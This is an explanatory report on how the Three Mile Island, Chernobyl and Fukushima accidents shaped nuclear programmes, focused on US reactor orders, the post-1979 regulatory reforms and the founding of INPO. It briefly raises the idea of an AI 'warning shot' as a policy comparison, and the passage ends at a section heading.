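# How single reactor accidents changed national nuclear programmes, and whether one AI incident could do the same

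## Reactor programmes and the three accidents

Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011) stand out among the accidents in the history of civil nuclear power. Each involved a meltdown, in which a reactor's fuel overheated and melted. Many accounts say that Three Mile Island stopped or reversed the American nuclear programme, Chernobyl the Italian one and Fukushima the German one. Nuclear power as a whole continued. *Chernobyl at 40 years* (Gale, 2026), a medical review of the accident, reports that more than 400 reactors now operate worldwide and over 50 more are under construction.

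### From order to closure

A national nuclear programme consists of the organisations that buy and run reactors, the regulator that licenses them, and the government that writes the law for both. The Soviet state ordered its own reactors, while electricity companies buy most reactors in the United States and Japan. The American regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent federal agency that opened in January 1975. According to *Nuclear Power's Role in Meeting Energy Demand While Combating Global Warming* (Andersen, 2026), the NRC examines the geology, hydrology and earthquake risk of the site, and grants a licence only if the applicant shows "reasonable assurance" that the reactor can run without undue risk to the public.

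A reactor that gets all the way through has this history:

1. A utility places a reactor order, a contract to buy the reactor. It signs years before construction ends and can still cancel.
2. The regulator reviews the site and design and issues a construction permit.
3. Builders start work, often with the rules still changing around them.
4. The finished reactor first supplies electricity. This is its grid connection, and it often comes a decade or more after the order.
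5. The reactor runs for some decades, until its owner or the government closes it.

Governments can interrupt the sequence at any point. A moratorium is a temporary official stop to building, licensing or running reactors, and a phase-out is a legal schedule for closing all of them.

Most of the money is spent before step 4. Nuclear fuel is cheap and the plant is expensive, so a delay adds cost while the plant earns nothing. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) puts the NRC's approval time at six to seven years, against about two years to build a gas plant. It also describes regulators adding requirements to plants already under construction. These changes, called backfits, can mean tearing out finished work. Companies worldwide have abandoned 90 unfinished reactors since the 1980s, 40 of them in the United States. Costs at two reactors in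 Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and the owners continued only after the federal government promised financial support. China has recently built reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each.

All this makes it hard to date the effect of an accident, because each stage records a decision from a different time. Take the United States after 28 March 1979, the day of the Three Mile Island meltdown. Andersen writes that the accident "froze" the American industry for decades. Makarin and colleagues write that the number of American plants had grown rapidly up to 1986 despite it. In Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a blog post about the same research, the claim is that Chernobyl ended American construction. These sound like contradictions, but they come largely from looking at different stages:

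- Orders show whether utilities still wanted to begin new reactors. American orders had been falling since the mid-1970s, before any accident.
- Construction starts show whether projects could still get permits and finance.
- Grid connections show what utilities had decided roughly ten years earlier. Reactors that joined the grid in the early 1980s were the product of orders from before the accident, which is why the fleet could grow while the order book was empty.
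- Cancellations show whether companies with money already in the ground thought it worth finishing. Two South Carolina utilities gave up on a pair of reactors as late as 2017, after delays and cost overruns.
- Closures show whether owners of working reactors gave up on them. On the Three Mile Island site itself, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the damaged Unit 2 never ran again, but its neighbour, Unit 1, operated until September 2019.

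So the industry appears to have stopped if we count orders, but a count of closures shows only one reactor lost, and the one next to it ran for another forty years. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, traces the slowdown after 1986 to longer construction delays in democracies. An effect of this kind would hardly show up in a count of orders.

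### The accidents

At Three Mile Island, near Middletown in Pennsylvania, part of the core of Unit 2 melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. Very little radioactive material escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received on average about 1 millirem above their usual dose, compared with about 6 from a chest X-ray and 100 to 125 a year from natural background in the area. Studies found no detectable effect on anyone's physical health, but the accident still frightened people. *Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet on the accident, reports that about half of the local population chose to stay and that the others were back within three weeks. It also reports that President Carter's commission found the most serious health effect to be short-lived stress.

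Chernobyl was a much more severe accident. Explosions destroyed Unit 4, which had no containment structure, and the open core burned and released radioactive material for more than a week. Soviet authorities waited 36 hours before telling local residents. They acknowledged the accident publicly on 28 April 1986, two days after it happened and after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. They moved 116,000 people out of the worst-affected area immediately, and the total relocated rose to about 350,000 over the following years. WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), which announced the findings of the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the three most affected governments, reports that the later relocations did little to reduce exposure. The Forum judged the effect on mental health to be the largest public health problem created by the accident.

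An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The Japanese government widened the evacuation zone from 3 to 10 to 20 kilometres as the accident unfolded, and more than 160,000 people left, some under orders and some out of fear. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* attributes one death to radiation, a worker with lung cancer, and 2,313 to the stress and disruption of evacuation, with the caveat that nobody can fully separate these from the effects of the tsunami. The chair of UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, said that no documented health effects among Fukushima residents could be directly attributed to radiation (UN Information Service, 2021).

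Chernobyl is the accident whose death toll people argue about, though there is little dispute over the early deaths. Our World in Data counts 30, two from the explosion and 28 from acute radiation syndrome, and the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeats UNSCEAR's figure of 28 for the syndrome. Gale, who treated the victims, counts 32. Estimates of later deaths depend on how one treats small doses to large numbers of people. The Chernobyl Forum projected up to 4,000 deaths from radiation over the lifetimes of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. About a quarter of any such group, some 150,000 people, will die of cancer anyway, so the projected increase is at most about 3%, which is unlikely to show up in any cancer registry.

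Estimates of deaths from Chernobyl rise as they cover more people. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (2018), by the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, covers the whole continent, as does Fairlie's higher estimate in *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath*. Greenpeace's 2006 figure, reported in Live Science's *Chernobyl vs. Fukushima*, is the highest of this group. The Forum, IARC and Fairlie all use the linear no-threshold model, in which every extra dose, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. Across hundreds of millions of people, even a tiny risk adds up to thousands of deaths. Our World in Data doubts that the model holds at such doses, partly because one study found cancer rates in Ukraine no higher closer to the plant, and estimates 300 to 500 deaths. Gale writes that most scientists accept the model, but that the only convincing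 increase in the data is about 7,000 extra thyroid cancers in children and adolescents, with fewer than ten deaths. He also attributes a prediction of 10,000 cancer deaths to the Forum, whose own announcement gives 4,000. None of these totals is a count of identified victims, and it seems wise to be suspicious of any single number.

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates the severity of nuclear events from 1 to 7. According to the Hong Kong Observatory, a group of experts designed it for the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, and a rating can change after further analysis. *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, an explanation from Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA), classes levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents, with each step up meaning an event about ten times more severe. The scale covers damage inside a plant as well as harm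 outside it, so Three Mile Island, at 5, cannot simply be treated as a hundredth of Chernobyl, at 7. The IAEA's leaflet on the scale lists Three Mile Island at 5 for severe damage to the core, and on releases alone it would be rated far lower.

Two accidents at level 7 can also release very different amounts of radioactive material. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the release at 5,200 petabecquerels for Chernobyl and 770 for Fukushima. A petabecquerel is a thousand trillion radioactive decays per second. Nuclear Engineering International reports UNSCEAR's separate ranges for iodine-131 and caesium-137, the two most important substances released at Fukushima.

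| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 28 March 1979 | 26 April 1986 | 11 March 2011 |
| Reactor type | Pressurised water | RBMK (water-cooled, graphite-moderated) | Boiling water |
| INES rating | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Release | Very small | 5,200 PBq | 770 PBq; UNSCEAR: 100–500 PBq of iodine-131 and 6–20 PBq of caesium-137 |
| Attributed deaths | None | 30 to 32 early deaths; fewer than 50 by mid-2005. Projected totals: Our World in Data 300–500; WHO up to 4,000; IARC 6,700–38,000; Fairlie about 40,000; Greenpeace up to 93,000 | 1 from radiation; 2,313 from the evacuation |
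| Evacuation | Partial; about half of local people stayed | 116,000 at once, about 350,000 in all | More than 160,000, including those who left by choice |

Three accidents are more than the engineers' models implied. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018) compared the record with the industry's own risk estimates. The most pessimistic standard estimate was one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That implies about one accident over the 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years that the world had accumulated. Three to five occurred, depending on whether Fukushima counts once or three times. The models implied about 0.1 large releases, and two to four occurred. Sornette and colleagues warn that such small numbers cannot support broad conclusions.

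If accidents are estimated to be very rare, a single one is evidence that the estimates are wrong, which gives a government a good reason to change course. That evidence may not apply to other reactor designs, however. Andersen argues that American design rules and licensing have made accidents like Chernobyl and Fukushima impossible or nearly so in the United States. This argument is strong for Chernobyl, because American utilities never used that reactor type, but weaker for Fukushima, whose reactors were an American design.

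### Cause, acceleration or credit

In each country, the accident may have changed the nuclear programme's course, sped up a change already under way, or been credited with a change it didn't affect. Telling these apart requires estimating the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the accident. The accident's effect is the difference between that and what did happen.

Comparing reactor orders before and after an accident can mislead if orders were already falling. Suppose a country's utilities order ten reactors one year, eight the next and six the year after, then four after an accident. Orders were already falling by two a year, so the accident's measured effect relative to that trend is zero. If the utilities had ordered only one, the accident would have accelerated the decline. If they had been ordering ten every year and then dropped to four, the drop would look much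 more like a change of course.

Real cases are harder to interpret, since a falling trend might have recovered by itself. There is also no clean comparison group, because every country with reactors heard about Chernobyl in the same week. GZERO Media (2026) notes that world nuclear capacity kept rising after Chernobyl, but more slowly. That is compatible with all three answers unless we know how fast it would otherwise have risen. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as one of several factors that made nuclear power a hard sell.

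An accident can also matter even if people learn little about reactors from it. Political scientists call a sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the political agenda and changes who has influence over it a focusing event. Britain after Chernobyl in 1986 may be an example. Makarin and colleagues found that members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy after the accident, but no more likely to speak about other questions of public safety. The coal industry had reasons to oppose nuclear power long before then. On this reading, the accident gave the industry's allies an audience, and the effect of a focusing event depends on who already has an argument to make.

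People now ask whether something similar could happen to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of developers build. In this debate, a warning shot is an AI failure that does visible harm short of catastrophe and could prompt action. Both supporters and opponents of slowing AI development draw the comparison with reactors. Supporters hope a warning shot could slow AI as they believe Three Mile Island slowed reactor building, with similarly few deaths. Opponents fear the same outcome and point to the coal that countries burned instead of building more reactors. Both groups assume that the accidents had the effects commonly attributed to them.

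## Three Mile Island and the end of US reactor orders

Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, accept that the accident raised costs and caused delays at reactors already under construction, but not that it explains why utilities stopped ordering new ones. They tested the case for blaming Three Mile Island for the decline of American nuclear power against the construction record. People who blame the accident usually argue that the NRC imposed so many new safety rules after March 1979 that reactors took far longer to build and became too expensive to compete with other sources of electricity. They also argue that the industry would have kept expanding through the 1980s without the accident and the reaction to it.

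### Orders before the accident

American utilities were slow to buy reactors because coal and oil were cheap and nobody knew whether a commercial reactor would be profitable. In *Three Mile Island* (2004), J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how the two main manufacturers persuaded them to buy. In 1963 General Electric offered to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse responded with its own fixed-price offers. The two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped, but by then utilities were buying reactors. In early 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power before the NRC existed, expected the country to have more than 1,000 reactors by 2000.

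The table combines Walker's figures with those in *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*, which Time published a year after the accident.

| Period | Reactors ordered in the US | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1955–65 | 22 | Walker |
| 1966–68 | 68 | Walker |
| 1971 | 23 | Walker |
| 1972 | 39 | Walker |
| 1973 | 44 or 41 | Walker; Time |
| 1975–78 | 11 over four years | Walker |
| 1978 | 2 | Time |
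| 1979 | 0 | Time |

The collapse began with the oil embargo of late 1973. Industry executives expected the embargo to help them, since reactors don't burn oil, but it raised the price of fuel for utilities' existing plants and worsened inflation, which made borrowing more expensive. A recession then slowed the growth in demand for electricity. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 nuclear plants they were building, licensing or planning. Fourteen months later they had delayed 122 and cancelled 9. In March 1978, a year before the accident, Business Week suggested that the industry might collapse altogether within ten years.

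Koomey and Hultman report that utilities eventually cancelled more than half of the reactors they had ordered, including every reactor ordered after 1973. About 40% of the cancellations came before 1979, a figure they repeated in *Three Mile Island: The driver of US nuclear power's decline?* (2013).

New orders are better evidence than cancellations that the decline began before the accident. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1974 and cancelled it in 1982 may well have done so because of the accident, but the accident can't explain why utilities had ordered only 11 reactors in the four years before March 1979. If we measure its effect against the trend, the accident reduced orders from two a year to none. Orders might have recovered in the 1980s without it, depending on why they had fallen.

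### Why utilities had stopped ordering

Koomey and Hultman give most weight to slowing growth in electricity demand. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, American electricity consumption grew by about 7% a year, a rate that doubles it in ten years. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1972, to open in 1982, would have expected its sales to double by then, but at 3% growth they would have risen by only a third.

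Many utilities made this mistake at once, which raised the reserve margin, the percentage by which generating capacity exceeds peak demand. Utilities aim for 15 to 20%, enough to cover breakdowns, and they achieved this from 1966 to 1973. The national margin then jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, and it stayed between 30 and 41% until 1984. A utility with that much spare capacity does not need another power station of any kind and has good reason to slow work on those it has begun, as Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, argued in January 1980. These figures are national, though, and Koomey and Hultman concede that only a state-by-state analysis could show how much of the delay at particular plants came from slack demand.

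High interest rates, which peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, made delays at half-built reactors far more expensive. They came too late to explain the slump of 1974 to 1978, but they coincided almost exactly with the new safety rules, so it is very hard to say how many of the cancellations in the early 1980s were due to the rules.

The industry caused some of its own trouble. Builders started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete, and changes to an unfinished design are likely to be expensive whoever asks for them. According to Walker, manufacturers had also gone from designs of 500 megawatts to 1,100 within a few years, when no operating unit was larger than about 200.

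Competition was the last of the economic causes. Until 1978 a utility that overspent on a reactor could usually expect to recover the money from its customers. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of that year opened power generation to independent companies. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, argues that this law brought nuclear construction to a halt, because investors now had to carry the risk of overruns and cancelled plants. Companies other than utilities generated 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 and almost 400 billion in 1995. The law can't have caused the slump in orders, which began in 1974, but it may be a large part of the reason orders never came back.

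Koomey and Hultman also include the public's loss of confidence in the industry, and here they count the accident as a pivotal cause, partly because the industry had assured people that one couldn't happen. But the accident came after a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and the defection of three General Electric engineers to the anti-nuclear movement.

Regulation could be responsible for the decline even if the accident was not. Roger Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, a series on why reactors cost so much more to build than gas plants, puts most of the responsibility on federal rules, several of which predate the accident. The government wrote its quality-assurance code for reactors largely in the 1960s. In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that regulators had to review environmental effects at every stage of licensing, and the Atomic Energy Commission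 stopped licensing for eighteen months while it rewrote its procedures. Time put the average construction period at about seven years in 1970 and twelve in 1980, and most of that increase must have come before 1979. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no accident like Three Mile Island.

### An estimate of 200 missing reactors

*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) gives the strongest estimate on the other side. It uses synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison country from a weighted mixture of real ones, with the weights chosen so that the mixture tracks the United States closely up to 1979. What the mixture does after 1979 is the estimate of what would have happened without the accident. By this measure, the United States would have roughly 300 reactors today, about 200 more than it has.

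They also respond to the 40% figure by pointing out that more than half of the cancellations came after the accident. Many of these were reactors already under construction. Utilities abandoned 32 such reactors between 1980 and 1984, compared with only 3 before the accident. This seems to be the best single piece of evidence for the accident's importance, because cancelling a reactor before construction costs little, whereas these companies abandoned concrete and steel they had already paid for.

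Still, those were also years of 20% interest rates and the largest surplus of power stations in decades, so a utility might have abandoned a half-built plant without any accident. Utilities had also placed most of their orders in the early 1970s, which left many half-built plants to abandon by 1980.

The figure of 200 depends on whether a mixture of other countries is a good guide to the United States. Other countries didn't pass the 1978 law, and in some of them a state-owned company built the reactors and could keep building through a bad decade. The paper's other results are also hard to believe. Poberejsky and Gex suggest that without the accident American reactors would be about three times as powerful and the grid nearly five times its actual capacity. With demand growing by 3% a year and later by 1%, it's unclear who would have bought the electricity. They also write that no new plant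 got a licence for 30 years. That is roughly right for construction permits, but utilities kept getting licences to run reactors they had begun in the 1970s, and Makarin and colleagues found that the fleet kept growing until Chernobyl.

### The Kemeny Commission and the new rules

The accident's clearest effects were on regulation. Two weeks later, President Carter set up a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, and gave it six months to report. The White House kept out anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commission took more than 150 depositions and reported on 30 October 1979.

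The commission's main finding was that people had failed more than machines. It thought the equipment was good enough that, without human errors, the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators' training was shallow. Alarms went off all over the control room with nothing to show which ones mattered, and no instrument clearly showed the water level in the reactor vessel or whether the relief valve was open.

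The commission also found that a similar sequence of failures had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where an operator stopped the loss of water by closing a second valve. Neither Babcock and Wilcox, which designed both plants, nor the NRC effectively alerted other owners. In the same year, an engineer named Carlyle Michelson drafted an analysis of how instruments could mislead operators in this situation. The company and the NRC both had copies, but neither followed it up.

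The commission concluded that the NRC, with its existing organisation, staff and attitudes, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. It made 44 recommendations, including replacing the NRC's panel of commissioners with a single administrator. A proposal for a moratorium on new construction permits narrowly failed to win a majority. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader complained that the result had "no teeth". A separate inquiry for the NRC, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, reached much the same conclusions in January 1980.

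In December 1979 Carter called nuclear power "an energy source of last resort" but said that the country could not abandon it or impose a long moratorium. His advisers worried that Senator Edward Kennedy or Governor Jerry Brown might use anti-nuclear feeling against him in the 1980 election, but they also had to consider rising oil prices and anxiety about petrol supplies. Carter kept the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's panel of commissioners and promised a new chairman from outside the agency.

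The NRC had already suspended new construction permits and operating licences while it worked out its reforms, and Carter asked it to finish within six months. Utilities expected to complete 38 reactors by the end of 1982, so the pause threatened to leave finished plants idle. The pause had little effect on orders because there were hardly any left to delay.

The reforms that followed included:

- New instruments in control rooms, to show directly the water level in the core and the position of the relief valve.
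- Stricter licensing of senior operators, with more training on simulators.
- A dedicated telephone line from every plant to the NRC, and a resident inspector at each one.
- Emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of a plant, where people might be exposed to radiation directly, and within fifty miles, where it might contaminate food.

Utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The NRC enforced its rules unevenly at first. Time reported that three plants closed early in 1980 because they hadn't met new requirements, but the NRC let 15 others keep running because their owners said they couldn't get the equipment in time.

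The emergency plans had the greatest political effect. From August 1980 the NRC would not license a new reactor without a satisfactory plan. It needed state and local governments to draw up these plans but could not compel them to. Several members of Congress pointed out that any state or county could now block a finished reactor by refusing to cooperate, but the Senate had already held three votes on letting the federal government write the plans instead, and narrowly rejected it each time. Before the accident, opponents of a plant had to persuade a regulator or a court, but now persuading a county could be enough.

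Utilities, even those with no doubts about reactor safety, also learned how much an accident could cost a plant's owner. Three Mile Island physically harmed almost nobody, but it severely damaged its owner's finances. Cleaning up Unit 2 took until 1990 and cost about $1 billion, of which the company's shareholders, customers and insurers paid about two-thirds. Unit 1, which the accident hadn't damaged, stayed shut until 1985 while regulators, courts and residents argued about it.

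### The cost of finishing half-built plants

The strongest evidence of harm from the new rules concerns plants that were under construction in March 1979. The NRC ordered backfits at many plants after the accident.

In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus tried to measure the accident's effect on construction costs by comparing 349 reactors in seven countries across different periods. They used the overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and later completed had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants. Because this measure excludes financing, Pielke attributes the increase to physical rework, and argues that backfits raised costs more than any other regulatory tool of the period.

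In a hostile reply, Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler argued that overnight costs hide the expense of slow construction, that Lovering and colleagues had picked their data selectively, and that early experimental and demonstration reactors distorted the trends. These objections mostly concern the study's wider conclusion, that reactor costs don't have to rise over time, and have little bearing on the American ratio.

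The figure of 2.8 compares later plants with earlier ones, and costs were already climbing quickly before 1979. The later plants faced the environmental reviews that followed the Calvert Cliffs ruling as well as the backfits. The accident's share of the increase must therefore be smaller than the ratio suggests, though nobody has shown by how much. There is also a bias in the other direction, because the study can include only completed reactors and utilities probably abandoned some of the worst-affected ones.

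Construction times offer a somewhat sharper test, because the timing of each project differs. Koomey and Hultman found that the quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took around five years. The minimum construction time rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell. If costs and delays had simply worsened every year, it would not have fallen. One explanation is that the 1973 and 1974 plants were far enough along in 1979 that new rules meant tearing out finished work, while builders of later plants could still change their designs. Koomey and Hultman call this suggestive but not conclusive, though it fits the view that the accident harmed a particular generation of plants.

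### Opinion, the film and the press

Accounts of national polling usually say that about 60% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants before the accident and 30% opposed it, and that opinion was evenly split soon afterwards. That is a large shift for a single event, but much of the rise in opposition seems to have come before 1979. Walker reports that in a 1960 national survey, 64% supported using atomic power for electricity and only 6% were against. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough.

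The shift in public opinion also fell well short of a general rejection. Time cited a Harris poll from early 1980 in which a majority still favoured nuclear power, but a similar majority opposed a plant in their own community. For anyone trying to build a reactor, the local opposition matters more. In Time's view, the organised anti-nuclear movement was only slightly stronger than before, but far more people felt uneasy.

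The film *The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near-disaster at a Californian reactor and a utility's attempts to cover it up. The title is an engineers' joke about a molten core sinking through the earth towards China. In one scene a physicist warns that a meltdown could make an area "the size of Pennsylvania" permanently uninhabitable. Nuclear companies sent journalists information packs to counter the film, and one utility executive said it had no scientific credibility.

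Only twelve days separated the film and the accident, so it would be very hard to separate their effects on public opinion in polls. The film probably gave people a story that the accident fitted. Its audience also already knew something about nuclear power. By one estimate, print coverage of the subject had grown by 400% between 1972 and 1976, and Nader had been attacking reactors on national television since 1972.

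News coverage during the crisis was alarming, partly because officials contradicted one another. The broadcaster Walter Cronkite told viewers that things "could get much worse", in a newscast that Poberejsky and Gex quote. Near the plant, though, trust seems to have collapsed later. In April 1979, 69% of local residents approved of how the government had managed the accident, but by the following March only 32% did. In the months between, the inquiries reported critical findings, and transcripts of the NRC's confused meetings during the crisis became public. At the NRC's public meetings in March 1980 about releasing radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building, people cursed its staff and called them liars and murderers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of the industry, advised the governor that the release would be harmless. It went ahead that summer with little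 trouble.

### Unit 1 and American reactors in 2026

Constellation Energy, the owner of Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, says it retired the reactor in 2019 "for economic reasons". The reactor was unprofitable but ran very well. Slides on the NRC's website show that in its final year it produced over 99% of the electricity it would have produced at full power all year (its capacity factor).

In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart the reactor, because Microsoft had agreed to buy power from it for 20 years. The company renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026), the federal government has lent $1 billion towards the work, and Constellation expects to return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027. The NRC finished its environmental review in September 2026 and found no significant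 impact. Constellation also needs the NRC to approve an exemption and three licence amendments. The licence would then run until 2034, and the company hopes to extend operation to 2054.

The local grid has been as much of a worry as the regulator. In April, Nuclear News' *Constellation seeks FERC help with Crane restart* (2026) reported that an analysis by PJM, the grid operator, suggested the plant might not be connected until 2031. Constellation sought to transfer connection rights from its Eddystone power station, near Philadelphia. Federal energy regulators approved the transfer of 760 megawatts in June, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

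Crane is one of three retired reactors, totalling 2.25 gigawatts, that are being brought back with support from Microsoft and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*. The economic conditions of the 1970s have partly reversed. Electricity demand is growing quickly again, and some of the largest buyers are willing to sign twenty-year contracts. Public opinion has also shifted, with about six in ten American adults now supporting nuclear power, according to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), whereas in 2020 opponents outnumbered supporters.

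The two new reactors that the Vogtle plant in Georgia added in 2023 and 2024 came in seven years late, and Pielke puts their final cost at about $35 billion. President Trump has set a target of ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and the government has announced an $80 billion partnership with companies to build some of them. But Rhodium Group found in late 2025 that the country still lacked firm contracts for repeated copies of one design. Utilities were unwilling to carry the risk of overruns themselves, which is close to the problem that Bradford traced to the 1978 law. Rhodium recommended that the government cover some of the overrun risk for the first few plants.

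The rules adopted after the accident are also under review. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to set clearer limits on backfits, the design changes during construction that did so much damage in the 1980s. Pielke notes that Congress hasn't written those limits into law, so a later president could undo them. Since the 1970s sixteen states have restricted new reactors in some way, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that they may do so for economic reasons but not for radiation safety. Rhodium counted eleven states that still had restrictions after Illinois lifted its moratorium.

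For now, much of the new money is going into existing plants. Google and Amazon have signed 20-year agreements that support more than $7 billion of spending by Constellation to add about 1,080 megawatts to its current reactors' output. On 27 October 2026 the Department of Energy offered the company a loan of up to $5 billion for such work, on conditions it has yet to meet, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE offers Constellation up to $5B for nuclear uprates* (2026). Rhodium counted 94 reactors in operation, and utilities ordered all of them in 1973 or earlier except the two new units at Vogtle.

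## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

A utility that ran its reactors well could still lose them through another company's mistake. Three Mile Island had one owner, but after the accident the NRC held up every utility's licences and wrote new rules for every plant. In response, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body in Atlanta that inspects and rates its members' plants. The best-known description of the utilities' predicament is the title of Joseph Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees interviewed well over a hundred people, described appalling safety practices before 1979, and saw INPO as a powerful force behind the improvement that followed.

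The utilities also shared liability for accidents under the federal Price-Anderson Act, which requires the owners of all American reactors to contribute if claims exceed the damaged plant's own insurance. Jack Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact" and argues that utilities only understood it after Three Mile Island.

### Who decided, and when

The dates don't fit accounts that credit the founding of INPO to President Carter's commission under John Kemeny. *Our history*, an account of INPO's origins, describes the founding in December 1979 as a response to the commission's recommendations, and Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* gives the same explanation.

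In April 1979 the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade association, set up a committee of eight senior executives to run the industry's response. Selby recalled in *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk he gave as chairman of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, that another industry committee soon recommended an institute to deal with plant operations. Four industry groups announced the institute on 28 June. Mattson (1979) recorded in an NRC memo, *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute*, that the planners wanted about 200 staff and hoped to open by January 1980. They still had to persuade some 250 chief executives.

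The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reported on 30 October. It recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and suggested that the "recently created" institute might do the job. The utilities had announced their plan for the institute four months before the report, although INPO was formally founded afterwards. They were already under pressure, since the commission had been at work since April and they must have expected it to recommend something similar.

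INPO's founders said that following the rules had not kept them safe. In March 1980 William Lee, a utility executive who chaired INPO's board, told the NRC's commissioners that the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation", and that utilities now understood their "interdependence", both for safety and for the future of nuclear energy (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1980). INPO had considered 107 candidates for president before choosing Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first commander of the USS Nautilus, the navy's first nuclear submarine. INPO had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities.

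### How it works

Wilkinson wanted evaluation teams to combine permanent staff with experienced people lent by utilities for a year or two. The borrowed operators would know good practice in a working plant, and would take home what they had seen elsewhere. INPO still works this way. It has a staff of 300, with about 60 more on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), an interview with an INPO vice president.

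A team watches people at work and compares what it sees with written objectives, for example that managers monitor daily activities closely enough. It writes a finding and a recommendation for each weakness. The team presents the results to the utility's chief executive in an exit meeting, and INPO rates the plant on a scale where 5 is the worst grade. INPO does not publish the report or the rating.

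The other chief executives do hear about poor performance. They meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where they discuss the evaluations. According to Claims Journal, the heads of poorly performing plants must explain their problems there and defend their plans for fixing them. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," said Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power. He also said he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but was less sure about its coal plants.

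INPO also collects reports of operating events, works out what they have in common and sends recommendations to every plant. This most directly addresses what went wrong before Three Mile Island, when other owners never heard about the similar failure at Davis-Besse in 1977. Between visits, INPO now monitors plants continuously, using data that all its members report in the same form. It gives each plant one of four levels of attention. Just under 70% of plants are at the lowest level, and INPO wants 90% there by 2030.

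Training is the part of the system backed by law. An NRC rule sets requirements for training programmes. The NRC leaves accreditation to a board run by INPO, but reviews the board's methods every year. Five board members, three of them from outside the utilities, decide each case, and programmes must renew their accreditation every six years.

Membership is voluntary, but Selby and the NRC's memo from August 1979 both mention the founders' plan to make participation a condition of a new mutual insurance scheme. Lee told the commissioners that INPO would certify which utilities qualified for cover against the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident. The utilities' insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), later required at least one company, and probably others, to send it every INPO evaluation. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible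 to get insurance.

INPO has no power to fine a plant or close it, but its inspections go further than the government's. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, described them as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO also examines the utility's headquarters, which the NRC seldom does.

### Peach Bottom

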